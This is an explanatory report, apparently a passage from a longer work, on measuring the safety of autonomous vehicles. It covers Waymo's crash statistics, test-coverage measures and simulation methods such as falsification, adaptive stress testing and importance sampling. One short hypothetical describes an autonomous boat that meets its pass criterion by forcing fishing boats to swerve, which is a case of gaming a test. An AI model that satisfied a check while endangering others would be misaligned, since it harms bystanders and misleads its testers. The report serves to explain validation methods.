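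Not knowing the type of mistake makes no difference if the monitor has never failed, but it can matter enormously after a single failure. In one example, the monitor makes one mistake after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who knows the type of mistake may need about 10 trillion further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. An assessor who doesn't know it would calculate a figure roughly a thousand times smaller and believe that this was cautious.

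This is because a sceptic can suppose that a good monitor almost never makes this type of error, even if it occasionally makes the other type, so the mistake is evidence that the monitor is bad. If the log omits the type of error, the calculation no longer includes this possibility. In the extreme case, the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor never makes that type of error, and then no finite amount of operation without failure restores confidence.

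These are worst cases, and Salako and Muhammad count decisions, which nobody has yet converted into miles or accidents. But it takes little effort for developers to record the type of each failure, and where the type is unknown, assessors can run the calculation for every possible mix of types and keep the least favourable result.

### Waymo's record

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, the successor to Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. It puts the reduction at 95%, which implies about three such crashes instead of the 58 expected of human drivers. Crashes with any reported injury were 82% lower, at roughly 183 instead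 of an expected 1,024.

Waymo plots 95% confidence intervals for these results, and their width can be calculated with the exact Poisson method it uses for its crash rates. By that method, three observed crashes are compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8. If the human figure is right, the true reduction is therefore between about 85% and 99% for serious crashes, and between about 79% and 85% for all injury crashes. Chance alone cannot explain differences this large, so the remaining question is whether the human figure is a fair comparison.

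Waymo builds its benchmark from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the areas where it operates, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most. The benchmark varies greatly by location. For serious crashes, it is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix. Waymo counts any crash in which something touched its car while the car was not parked, regardless of fault. It raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for an estimated 32% that are not reported to the police, but makes no such correction for serious crashes.

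The benchmark does not adjust for time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night. Waymo also uses police reports to classify injuries as serious, and marks a case "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. Only three cases were classified as serious, so if three of the unknown cases were also serious, the improvement would fall from 95% to 90%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, carried out a separate check. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash descriptions that companies had filed with the federal government. Because companies have to report far more crashes than people do, they judged which ones an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Until 2025, companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often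 than people* (2026), Waymo had 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower.

Allowing for sampling error on 64 crashes, the overall reduction is between about 59% and 75%. This range does not include uncertainty from the coders' judgement. But human drivers would have had about 200 such crashes over the same distance, so the coders would have had to wrongly dismiss about 136 reportable Waymo crashes to erase the difference.

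The results varied between cities. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that the San Francisco figure might reflect inconsistencies in what gets reported to the police. Waymo's own figures for that city show a 90% reduction in injury crashes, so the choice of outcome and benchmark has a large effect on the result.

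The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted two other limits. Waymo did not drive on freeways during the study, and freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Its cars also often travel empty, so fewer people are in them to be hurt. Empty cars probably explain only a small part of the difference, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment. Streetsblog USA objected in a headline that the human standard itself is far too low.

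No one can yet make the same comparison for Waymo's competitors, because they must report crashes but don't publish their driverless mileage. Teoh and colleagues also warn that reading every crash description by hand will become impossible as fleets grow.

### Why deaths are harder to judge

At RAND's rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison and does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes. Its "serious injury or worse" category includes fatal crashes, so the cases it has classified can include no more than about three.

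The count of fatal crashes is probably not zero. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. The Waymo was not at fault, but both Waymo's method and the human statistics include such crashes.

With no fatal crashes, the upper limit on the rate, with 95% confidence, would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate. With one it would be 1.75, and with three it would be 2.86. None of these results would show that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers do. They would not show that the cars cause more deaths either, since even three fatal crashes would be about what RAND's rate predicts.

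RAND's rate is also only a rough benchmark for Waymo. It covers every kind of road and vehicle, including rural highways, motorcycles and heavy trucks, while Waymo's figures come from city streets. It is also a rate of people killed, whereas Waymo counts its vehicles involved in crashes. If the right human rate for Waymo's streets were half of RAND's, the expected number of deaths would be about 1.5, and even a record of no deaths would be weak evidence of safety.

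There is indirect evidence about deaths. If deaths fell by as much as serious injuries, Waymo's cars would be far safer than human drivers. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But human drivers got into these crashes, so the simulations cannot reveal fatal mistakes that only a machine would make.

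Waymo may soon have direct evidence about its cars' death rate. If the true rate were 80% below RAND's figure for human drivers, a record of about 580 million miles would have a better than 80% chance of showing that it was lower. That is a little over twice the distance Waymo had covered by June 2026, and its cars drive millions of miles a week. RAND's estimate of billions of miles applies to a car that is only slightly better than a human driver. But Waymo could collect this evidence only by putting its cars into service first.

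### What if the assumptions are wrong?

The zero-failure rule assumes a constant failure rate. If the rate rises as sensors and brakes age, a test without failures gives an upper limit only on the average rate over the ages tested, so testing new cars gives no limit for old ones.

It also assumes that the outcome of each mile is independent of the others. A thousand cars driving through the same dry month encounter much the same weather, so their miles are not independent tests. Salako and Muhammad found that when an assessor doubts independence, a growing record without failures first raises confidence and then lowers it. A very long run without failures starts to look like a sign that conditions have stayed easy.

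Independence matters most for common-cause failures, such as a bad map update that disables every car at once. Adding cars does not increase exposure to such a failure, so exposure should be measured in calendar time. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020. Even if no such failure had occurred in six years, the rule of three would support only a claim that the average rate is less than one every two years, however many miles the fleet had driven.

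Waymo's total mileage also combines many software and hardware versions. If some versions are safer than others, the combined record doesn't give the failure rate of the version now in use. Waymo acknowledges that analyzing each version separately would reduce statistical power.

Finally, the miles have to resemble future use. Suppose a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death, and 1% of those miles are in heavy rain. The upper limit on the death rate in heavy rain is then 109 per 100 million miles, 100 times the overall limit. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more miles a fleet might need in a second city after 69 million failure-free miles in the first. An assessor who is 99% sure that the second city is no more dangerous needs another 19 million miles there, and one who is 80% sure needs 170 million. Waymo's record comes from cities with almost no snow, so it provides no direct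 evidence about driving in a northern winter.

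## How is test coverage measured, and what does each measure miss?

Coverage is the share of a defined set that the tests have exercised. It can reveal a missing condition if that condition is in the set, whereas a mileage total cannot. Waymo's total, for example, doesn't show that its record contains almost no driving in snow. Engineers have measured coverage of lines of code, artificial neurons, combinations of settings and traffic scenarios, and the same tests can cover 100% of one set and almost none of another.

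### Code coverage

Testers of ordinary software measure how much of the program ran. Statement coverage is the share of the program's statements that the tests executed. Branch coverage is the share of its branches, so full coverage requires the tests to take both paths at every yes-or-no choice. Developers of the most critical aircraft software must also achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests showing that every condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

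Suppose the coast guard's boat turns away if its radar or its camera reports an object and the object is within 500 metres. Two tests, one in which the boat turns and one in which it doesn't, are enough for full branch coverage. Both could pass even if a programmer had forgotten to include the camera. MC/DC takes four:

| Radar reports object | Camera reports object | Within 500 m | Boat turns |
|---|---|---|---|
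| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | No |

Each condition has two tests that differ only in that condition and have different outcomes. A decision with *n* conditions usually needs *n* + 1 tests, compared with 2ⁿ for all combinations. Even so, Kuhn (2023), in *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods*, puts testing and verification at 88% of the cost of life-critical aviation software, compared with about 50% for consumer software.

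Code coverage cannot reveal missing code. If the boat's program has no rule for fishing nets, testers can run all of it without putting a net in the water. Even for the code that exists, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) cite earlier research in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* suggesting that code coverage may not correlate with the number of defects that tests detect.

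A neural network's behaviour depends mostly on learned numbers, so a single photograph may execute nearly every line of its code. Kuhn concludes that modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) does not suit neural networks. The Department of Defense cautions that code coverage does not necessarily show whether a whole autonomous system has been tested adequately.

### Neuron coverage

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced a substitute. A neural network consists of many small units, called neurons, each of which computes a number from its inputs. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold, *t*, in at least one test:

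neuron coverage = (neurons with an output above *t* in at least one test) / (all neurons)

The same test can get very different coverage scores depending on the threshold the tester chooses. In an example from Harel-Canada and colleagues, four of six neurons exceed a threshold of 0, so coverage is 67%, but only one exceeds a threshold of 0.75, so coverage is 17%.

To test whether higher coverage improves tests, researchers modified two algorithms that alter an image slightly until a network misreads it, so that the altered images also activated more neurons. They generated 2,095 test sets for eight networks, two of which steer cars. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and the number of defects found, and 33 showed a negative correlation. Raising coverage also tended to make the images less natural.

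Earlier studies had been more favourable to coverage measures. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests this is because the test generators in those studies were already searching for inputs that fool the network, and this search probably found the faults regardless of coverage. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) also found several coverage measures to be poor indicators of how many faults a test set exposes.

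Some newer measures don't use the threshold. One, Neural Coverage (NLC), measures how widely the neurons' outputs spread and how they vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that the NLC score can fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 from a neuron, the variance is 100. Two further tests that produce +5 and −5 lower it to 62.5. NLC's designers proposed updating the score only when it rises, but the score then depends on the order of the tests, so it ends at 100 if the larger outputs come first and 62.5 if they come last. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester cannot use it to decide when to stop.

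*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested neuron coverage on language models, including versions of BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than random noise did. The measures were better at tracking variety. They responded correctly to the spread of inputs in 26 of 33 configurations and to the spread of categories in 30. A developer can therefore use neuron coverage to spot a repetitive test set, but a high score is very weak evidence that the tests would find errors.

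### Combinations of conditions

Testers can also measure coverage of the inputs, ignoring what happens inside the machine. Suppose the coast guard describes its boat's surroundings with ten factors, such as wave height, visibility, light and traffic, and gives each factor five values. That makes 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, possible combinations, which would take more than 18 years to run at one simulated test a minute.

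A failure may occur whenever two particular settings coincide, regardless of the other settings. With ten factors and five settings for each, there are 45 ways to choose two factors and 25 ways to set them, which makes 1,125 pairs of settings. For three factors there are 120 × 125, or 15,000, triples. Each test contains 45 pairs and 120 triples, so a short list of tests can contain them all. Such a list is called a covering array. A test set's *t*-way coverage is the share of all possible combinations of settings for *t* factors that it contains.

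| Factors that must coincide (*t*) | Settings to cover | Fewest tests that could cover them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,125 | 25 |
| 3 | 15,000 | 125 |
| 4 | 131,250 | 625 |
| 6 | 3,281,250 | 15,625 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 |

The last column is a lower limit, 5ᵗ, and real covering arrays usually need more tests than this.

Testers can also calculate *t*-way coverage for tests chosen in some other way. Kuhn gives an example with four yes-or-no factors and four tests: 0000, 0110, 1001 and 0111. Four factors form six pairs, each with four possible settings, so there are 24 pairs of settings. The tests contain 19 of them, so two-way coverage is 79%, although the tests cover only 4 of the 16 full combinations. The calculation also shows which pairs of settings are missing. In this example, the second and third factors always have the same value, so the tests would miss any fault that occurs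 only when they differ.

Testing only pairs or triples of factors makes sense only if few failures need more factors. NIST, the US standards institute where Kuhn works, studied this in ordinary software. In 15 years of recall data for medical devices, a single factor triggered 65% of software faults, and one or two factors triggered 96%. Databases, browsers, servers and network software showed a similar pattern, although some of their faults involved more factors. Kuhn reports no failure involving more than six.

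NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* warns that testing pairs is not enough and recommends testing all combinations of four to six factors. For the boat, moving from three-way to six-way combinations would raise the minimum from 125 tests to 15,625, which is practical in simulation but not at sea. Mature software may need these larger combinations more than new software does. According to Kuhn, programs with more testing or more users have fewer single-factor failures, presumably because people find and fix the simple ones first. The failures left in a robotaxi after years of development may mostly involve several factors.

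This evidence may not carry over to learned components. In ordinary software, a fault often follows from a condition that a programmer wrote, such as a pressure below 10 together with a volume above 300. Every test that meets the condition fails, so one such test is enough to find the fault. A neural network has no such written condition, and it may detect a pedestrian in the rain at dusk but miss the same pedestrian half a metre to the left. One successful test is therefore weak evidence that the network will detect all pedestrians in those conditions.

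The factors are also a simplification. A tester might divide visibility into five bands, but the network responds to thousands of pixels and may fail at an untested value within a band. Kuhn lists two reported driving failures that seem to involve only a few factors. In one, a camera missed a white truck against a bright sky (two factors). In the other, sensors missed signs, lane markings and pedestrians because of the car's angle, the rain and the direction of the sun (three factors). But people naturally explain accidents with a few factors they can name, and Kuhn treats it as an open question whether small numbers of factors also account for the failures of autonomous systems.

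Studies of learned models disagree about whether coverage correlates with errors. Li and colleagues claim that it does not for natural inputs, but *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) disputes this and reports a correlation for images of handwritten digits. Kuhn describes a more practical case, in which researchers trained models to find aircraft in satellite images. A model trained on 21,151 images of Southern California performed worse on Northern California, but one trained on 10,849 images of Northern California performed no worse on Southern California. The researchers described each image by 12 features with three values each. The northern set, though about half the size, lacked only 2% of the pairs of values found in the southern set, while the southern set lacked 12% of those found in the northern set. This is a single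 comparison, but it suggests that developers can use combination coverage to detect when their data do not represent the place where they plan to use a model.

### Scenarios and situations

A list of settings leaves out the order of events. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) defines a scenario as a sequence of scenes that develops over time, where each scene is a snapshot of the road, the weather and the other road users. Scenario coverage is the share of catalogued scenarios that the tests have run. Situation coverage is the share of situations the vehicle might face that the tests include, whether outside the vehicle, such as a blocked lane, or within it, such as a failed sensor. Requirements coverage is the share of written requirements that at least one test checks, and operational design domain coverage is the share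 of the domain's conditions that the tests include.

All these percentages depend on how finely testers divide the range of test conditions. Suppose they describe a scenario in which another car cuts in by the speeds of the two cars and the gap between them. If they divide each quantity into five bands, there are 125 cells, and 125 tests can cover them all. If they use 50 bands, there are 125,000 cells, and the same tests cover 0.1%. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes this as a trade-off between testing effort and coverage. A developer who must report a high percentage therefore has a reason to choose wide bands. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a finding that existing ways of choosing parameters offer no systematic method of determining what coverage would be meaningful.

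The test environment can also limit coverage. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) notes that the ten built-in maps of Carla, a driving simulator, contain only two roundabouts between them. A developer could run a car along random routes for a very long time and hardly test it on roundabouts.

Most counts also give every condition the same weight. If tests cover 95 of the 100 conditions in a robotaxi's domain, coverage is 95%, even if the other five include rain and make up a third of driving in the city where the car will work. Testers can correct for this with the operational profile if they have one, but they can't make the list of conditions complete. The Department of Defense estimates that weather, terrain, traffic, teammates and adversaries can easily combine in billions to trillions of ways, so any list short enough to test will leave out most of those combinations.

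### Estimating what nobody has seen

Field data can indicate how much a list leaves out. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. It uses the number of types that have appeared exactly once, *N*₁, and the total number of observations, *N*:

chance that the next observation is of a new type ≈ *N*₁/*N*

Suppose a robotaxi fleet logs 100,000 encounters with other road users and obstacles, sorts them into types and finds 50 types that occurred only once. The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next encounter will be of a new type as 50 in 100,000, or one in 2,000. If one encounter were removed from the log at random, its type would be absent from the rest of the log only if it was one of those 50, which has a 50 in 100,000 chance. The next encounter on the road has almost the same chance of being a type that is absent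 from the log.

The estimate covers all unseen types together and does not measure how many there are or how dangerous they might be. It also assumes that future encounters will resemble those in the log, so a fleet cannot rely on it when moving to a new city. The result depends on how encounters are sorted into types. Under the label "object on road", a mattress and a ladder would count as the same type, whereas narrower labels would create more singletons. If the car's own software labels the encounters, it may put an unfamiliar object in a familiar category and make the estimate too low.

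A related calculation gives the amount of random testing needed to meet every scenario on a known list. Mathematicians call this the coupon-collector problem, after people who buy packets until they have a complete set of cards. If *n* scenarios are equally likely, the average number of draws needed is

*n*(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*) ≈ *n*(ln *n* + 0.58)

If a simulator picks at random from 1,000 equally likely scenarios, it needs about 7,500 draws on average to generate every scenario at least once. A tester who wants a 95% chance of having seen them all needs about 9,900 draws, and could use that number as a stopping rule.

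On real roads, some scenarios are much rarer than others, and the rarest one determines how long the process takes. If one of the 1,000 occurs once in a million encounters, a 95% chance of meeting it requires about three million encounters, by the same arithmetic as the zero-failure rule. Testers who know about that scenario can stage it instead of waiting. For scenarios that nobody has listed, testers know neither *n* nor the frequency of the rarest one, so they can't use the formula to decide when to stop.

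Rare events may also be so varied that finding them one by one achieves little. Suppose unfamiliar events make up one encounter in 1,000. If there are ten types, each occurring once in 10,000 encounters, a fleet will almost certainly have met them all after 100,000 encounters, and engineers can deal with each one. If there are 10,000 types, each occurring once in ten million encounters, the fleet will have met only about 1% of them. Even if engineers dealt with all of those, unfamiliar events would still make up one encounter in 1,010.

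This is the heavy-tail objection to treating safety as a list of rare cases to work through. The Good-Turing estimate can detect the problem but not remove it. After 100,000 encounters, the fleet with ten types of unfamiliar event would probably have no types it had seen exactly once, while the fleet with 10,000 types would have about 99. Engineers working on the second fleet would do better to make the car respond safely to unfamiliar events in general, for example by slowing down early, than to add a rule for each one.

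### Hazards missing from the list

Some omissions never appear in field data because the system has not yet operated. The Department of Defense gives the example of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews and was about to begin flight testing. A team of experts then applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a structured way of looking for hazards in how a system's parts control one another.

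STPA has four steps. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. For every control action, they ask whether it would be dangerous to omit it, give it, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or too late. They then work out how each dangerous case could arise.

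The team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the flight test procedures. Handovers between the human and the software were ambiguous in some cases, and the protection meant to keep the aircraft within its flight limits was inadequate. The manoeuvre for returning control from the software to a human, which was supposed to be the safe option, could itself be hazardous. Any of these problems could cause an accident without a component failing. Tests that covered every hazard listed in the earlier reviews would still have missed them.

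The case shows that a set of identified hazards can pass the mandatory reviews and still be badly incomplete. It does not show that the 50 issues would have caused 50 accidents, or that STPA found everything. STPA produces no probabilities, and the quality of its results depends on the people who apply it.

A test suite with full coverage can also have a bad pass criterion. Suppose a coast guard tests an autonomous boat's collision avoidance in every combination of weather and traffic on its list, and the boat passes if it stays at least 50 metres from other vessels. The boat could pass every test by cutting across the bows of fishing boats and forcing them to swerve, and adding tests with the same criterion would not identify this as a fault.

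### From coverage to risk

In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) argue that even 100% coverage leaves the remaining risk unknown. They propose measuring the probability of failure per scenario (pfs) for scenarios drawn at random from real operation. Like the overall failure rate, the pfs is an average weighted by how often each type of scenario occurs, so testers can calculate it from scenario results only if they know those frequencies.

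Their model can also compare two ways of allocating tests. Suppose testers can run 10,000 tests across 100 types of scenario, and the car has a single fault, which makes it fail in 1% of the scenarios of one type. If they divide the tests evenly among the types, they run 100 tests of that type and have a 63% chance of finding the fault. If they sample scenarios as they occur in ordinary driving, their chance depends on how common that type is. It is about 1% if the type makes up 0.01% of driving, and almost 100% if it makes up 20%.

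Dividing the tests evenly is therefore much better at finding the fault in the rare type of scenario. But that fault would cause only one failure in a million scenarios, while the same fault in the common type would cause one in 500. Zhao and colleagues warn that a method can find more bugs and still improve safety less.

Dividing tests evenly among scenario types also supports a weaker claim if nothing fails. By the zero-failure rule, 10,000 random scenarios without a failure show with 95% confidence that the pfs is below 0.03%. Suppose testers instead run 100 tests of each type, and one type makes up 20% of driving. The failure rate for that type could be as high as 3%, because only 100 tests apply to it. The limit on the overall pfs is then 20% of 3%, or 0.6%, which is 20 times higher than with random scenarios, even though the tests covered every type on the list.

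Developers need to measure the shares to use the pfs. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* describes using driving data to estimate how many times an hour a system will meet each scenario. The estimates will be least reliable for the rarest scenarios, and they will change as cities build and dig up roads. Zhao and colleagues leave open what pfs would be acceptable and whether "per scenario" is a better unit than "per trip".

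## How can testers find rare failures without waiting for them?

Testers can use failure search, in which an algorithm looks for plausible conditions that make the system fail. Simulating scenarios at random, in the proportions of real operation, takes an enormous number of runs to estimate the rate of rare failures, just as test driving takes an enormous number of miles. Other methods make failures common in simulation, then adjust the estimated rate to account for the change. All simulation results hold only as far as the simulator matches reality.

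### Why random simulation is slow

If a system fails in a share *p* of scenarios, testers who run *N* independent simulations can expect *Np* failures. They estimate *p* by dividing the number of failures by *N*. The standard error of a proportion is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*), and dividing this by *p* gives the error relative to the quantity itself:

relative error = √((1 − *p*)/(*Np*)) ≈ 1/√(*Np*)

As in test driving, the precision depends on the number of failures observed. For a relative error of *ε*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, give the number of runs as roughly

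*N* ≈ 1/(*pε*²)

To estimate a failure probability of one in a million with a relative standard error of 10%, testers would need *N* = 1/(10⁻⁶ × 0.01), or 100 million runs, about 100 of which would fail. The estimate would fall within 10% of the true probability only about two times in three. To be within 10% with 95% confidence, they would need 384 million runs. If each run takes a minute of computing, 100 million runs would take about 190 years on one computer, or about ten weeks on 1,000.

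*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) divides safety validation into three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. In each task, an algorithm controls disturbances to the system, such as wind, sensor noise and the behaviour of other road users. The algorithms treat the system as a black box, so testers can use them without knowing how the system's software works.

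### Falsification: scoring near misses

Falsification is the search for a sequence of disturbances that makes a system break a stated safety rule. Nearly every run passes, so a pass-or-fail result gives the search almost no information. Testers therefore score each run by how close it came to breaking the rule.

1. They write the rule in a formal language such as signal temporal logic, which describes quantities that change over time. A rule for the coast guard's boat might be "at all times, the distance to every other vessel is at least 50 metres".
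2. They run a simulation and calculate its robustness, a score that is positive if the run obeyed the rule and negative if it broke it. For the boat, this is the smallest distance during the run minus 50.
3. An algorithm changes the disturbances to lower the score, and repeats this until the score drops below zero or the computing budget runs out.

In one run the boat might come no closer than 400 metres to a fishing vessel, for a score of 350. If the fishing vessel turns ten seconds earlier, the closest distance falls to 90 metres and the score to 40. The algorithm tries more variations on that turn until one brings the boat within 30 metres of the fishing vessel. The score is then −20, and the testers have a failure they can replay.

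A poorly chosen score can mislead the search. Corso and colleagues give a rule that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. The score at any moment is the larger of the two margins, where each margin is the separation minus its limit. If the aircraft are 2,500 feet apart horizontally and 900 feet apart vertically, the margins are 2,000 and 800, so the score is 2,000. If one aircraft descends until the vertical gap is 90 feet, the score is still 2,000, so it doesn't show the algorithm that a failure is closer. Dividing each margin by its limit fixes this, because the score then falls from 8 to 4.

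Some algorithms adjust a whole sequence of disturbances at once, while others build a tree of partial runs and extend the promising branches. One version starts from a collision and works backwards in time. Corso and colleagues report that it was better at finding rare failures of an adaptive cruise control system but needed more computation.

Cameras make the search much larger, since an image has thousands of pixels. Testers can shrink it by running the simulator twice, once with perfect perception and once with the worst possible perception. If the car is safe even with the worst perception, the images do not matter in that situation, and a crash with perfect perception has another cause. Testers therefore only need to search for troublesome images in situations where the two runs give different results.

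A search that finds no failures does not prove that the system is safe. The algorithm may have run out of time or got stuck on a near miss that no small change can turn into a failure.

### Adaptive stress testing: finding the likeliest failure

Falsification can also find failures too easily. An oncoming car can always swerve into the lane at the last moment, but engineers learn little about the system from a crash that no driver could have avoided. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) therefore look for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. This requires a model of how likely each disturbance is.

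They train a software agent to choose the disturbances at every time step by reinforcement learning. Its reward has three parts:

- at each step, the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose, so that unlikely disturbances cost more;
- if the run ends without a failure, a penalty equal to the miss distance, such as the smallest gap between two aircraft;
- if the run ends in a failure, a fixed bonus.

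Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely sequence that ends in failure earns the highest reward. For example, a last-second swerve with a probability of one in a million adds −13.8 to the reward. A crash that needs a late-braking car, a noisy sensor reading and a patch of wet road, each with an independent probability of one in 20, adds −9.0. This crash is more likely overall, at one in 8,000, so the agent learns to produce it instead of the swerve.

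Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that advises pilots how to avoid mid-air collisions, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing it. Because the prototype was a compiled program with a hidden internal state, the agent could control only the seeds of the simulator's random number generator, but this was enough to replay any run and branch off from it. The team searched for likely near-collisions between two and three aircraft and reported its findings to the developers. In another version of the method, the agent earns a reward when one system fails and a baseline system does not. The team used this version to look for encounters that ACAS X handled worse than its predecessor, TCAS.

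The early work used tree search to explore sequences. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) replaced this with a deep neural network, which found failures that were more likely to occur and used less computation.

The most likely single sequence may still not belong to the most common kind of failure. If one kind can occur through only one sequence, with a probability of one in a million, and another can occur through 1,000 sequences, each with a probability of one in ten million, the second kind is 100 times as common overall, but adaptive stress testing would report the first.

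### Importance sampling: making failures common and reweighting them

To estimate the total probability, testers can simulate dangerous conditions far more often than they occur and give each failure a smaller weight. This is importance sampling. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of scenario *x* in real operation and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the simulation, the estimate is

P(failure) ≈ (1/*N*) × the sum of *p*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*) over the runs that failed

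Suppose another car cuts in dangerously in one real scenario in 10,000, and the robotaxi crashes in 1% of those cases, so that the crash probability is one in a million. Testers make the cut-in happen in half of their simulations. Each run with a cut-in then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 20,000 runs they see about 10,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes, and the estimate is

100 × 0.0002 / 20,000 = 0.000001

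This is the correct answer, with a relative error of about 10%, from 5,000 times fewer runs than random simulation would need.

How much this method reduces the number of runs needed depends on knowing which scenarios are dangerous. Suppose the robotaxi also has a fault unrelated to cut-ins that causes a crash in one ordinary scenario in a million. The true crash probability is then two in a million. The 10,000 runs without a cut-in have only a 1% chance of including such a crash, so the testers would almost certainly report half the true figure. The formula is unbiased only because about one such study in 100 would include this kind of crash, and its weight of 2 would raise that study's estimate to about 100 in a million.

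The ideal *q* would generate only failures, in their natural proportions, but choosing it requires already knowing what testers are trying to find out. The cross-entropy method approximates it. Testers run a batch of simulations, take the worst-scoring 1% to 20%, shift the simulation towards the conditions in those runs, and repeat. They can also learn where to look from older versions of the system that fail more often, provided that the new version fails in similar ways.

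Multilevel splitting estimates the probability of a rare event by dividing it into a series of more common ones. If one run in ten comes within 400 metres of another vessel, one in ten of those comes within 250 metres, and so on through six levels, the probability of reaching the last level is one in a million. At each level, testers discard the safer runs, copy the others and vary the copies slightly. If the runs at each level were independent, about 5,400 per level, or 32,400 in total, would give a relative error of 10%. Real studies need more runs because the copies resemble one another.

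*Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues that MIT Press scheduled for November 2026, covers these methods together. It starts with falsification and probability estimation, then moves to formal methods such as reachability analysis, which calculates the states a system could reach. Unlike a search, reachability analysis can prove that a failure is impossible, though only for the mathematical model that the engineers analysed.

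### How many tests the methods save

O'Kelly and colleagues applied the cross-entropy method to a simulated stretch of Interstate 80 in California. A model trained on videos of real highway traffic controlled the five cars around the car under test. Dangerous events, in which the time to collision fell below a threshold, were 2 to 20 times as common as with random sampling in the same simulator. The traffic the method generated tended to box the car in, and the cars behind it drove 20% faster.

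The cross-entropy method improved precision only modestly for a driving system that relied mainly on lidar (laser ranging). In 1.3 million random runs, the estimated probability of the rarest event was 12.4 in a million, with a standard error of 3.1. With 100,000 runs each, the cross-entropy method gave 19.8 with an error of 8.9, and random sampling gave 20 with an error of 14.1. But the cross-entropy method had first used 500,000 runs to learn which conditions to sample more often. By the formula for a proportion, using all 600,000 runs for random sampling would have reduced the error to about 4.5. The method looked better for a camera-based system, where 20,000 learning runs made dangerous events up to 18 times as common in testing.

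Long scenarios with many vehicles are harder, because a run's weight is the product of the weights of all its decisions. If the simulation makes each of 100 decisions 10% more or less likely than in real traffic, the weights can range from less than 0.0001 to more than 37,000, so a few runs can dominate the estimate. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) dealt with this by letting traffic behave naturally except for a few dangerous manoeuvres at selected moments.

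In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to set the probability, at each moment, that the most critical nearby vehicle makes a dangerous move. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed in a related task because almost none of the training data was relevant to crashes. The team therefore removed the time steps in which no manoeuvre by another vehicle would affect the crash risk, over 99% of the total, and trained the network on the rest.

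The table compares the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Setting | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
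| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

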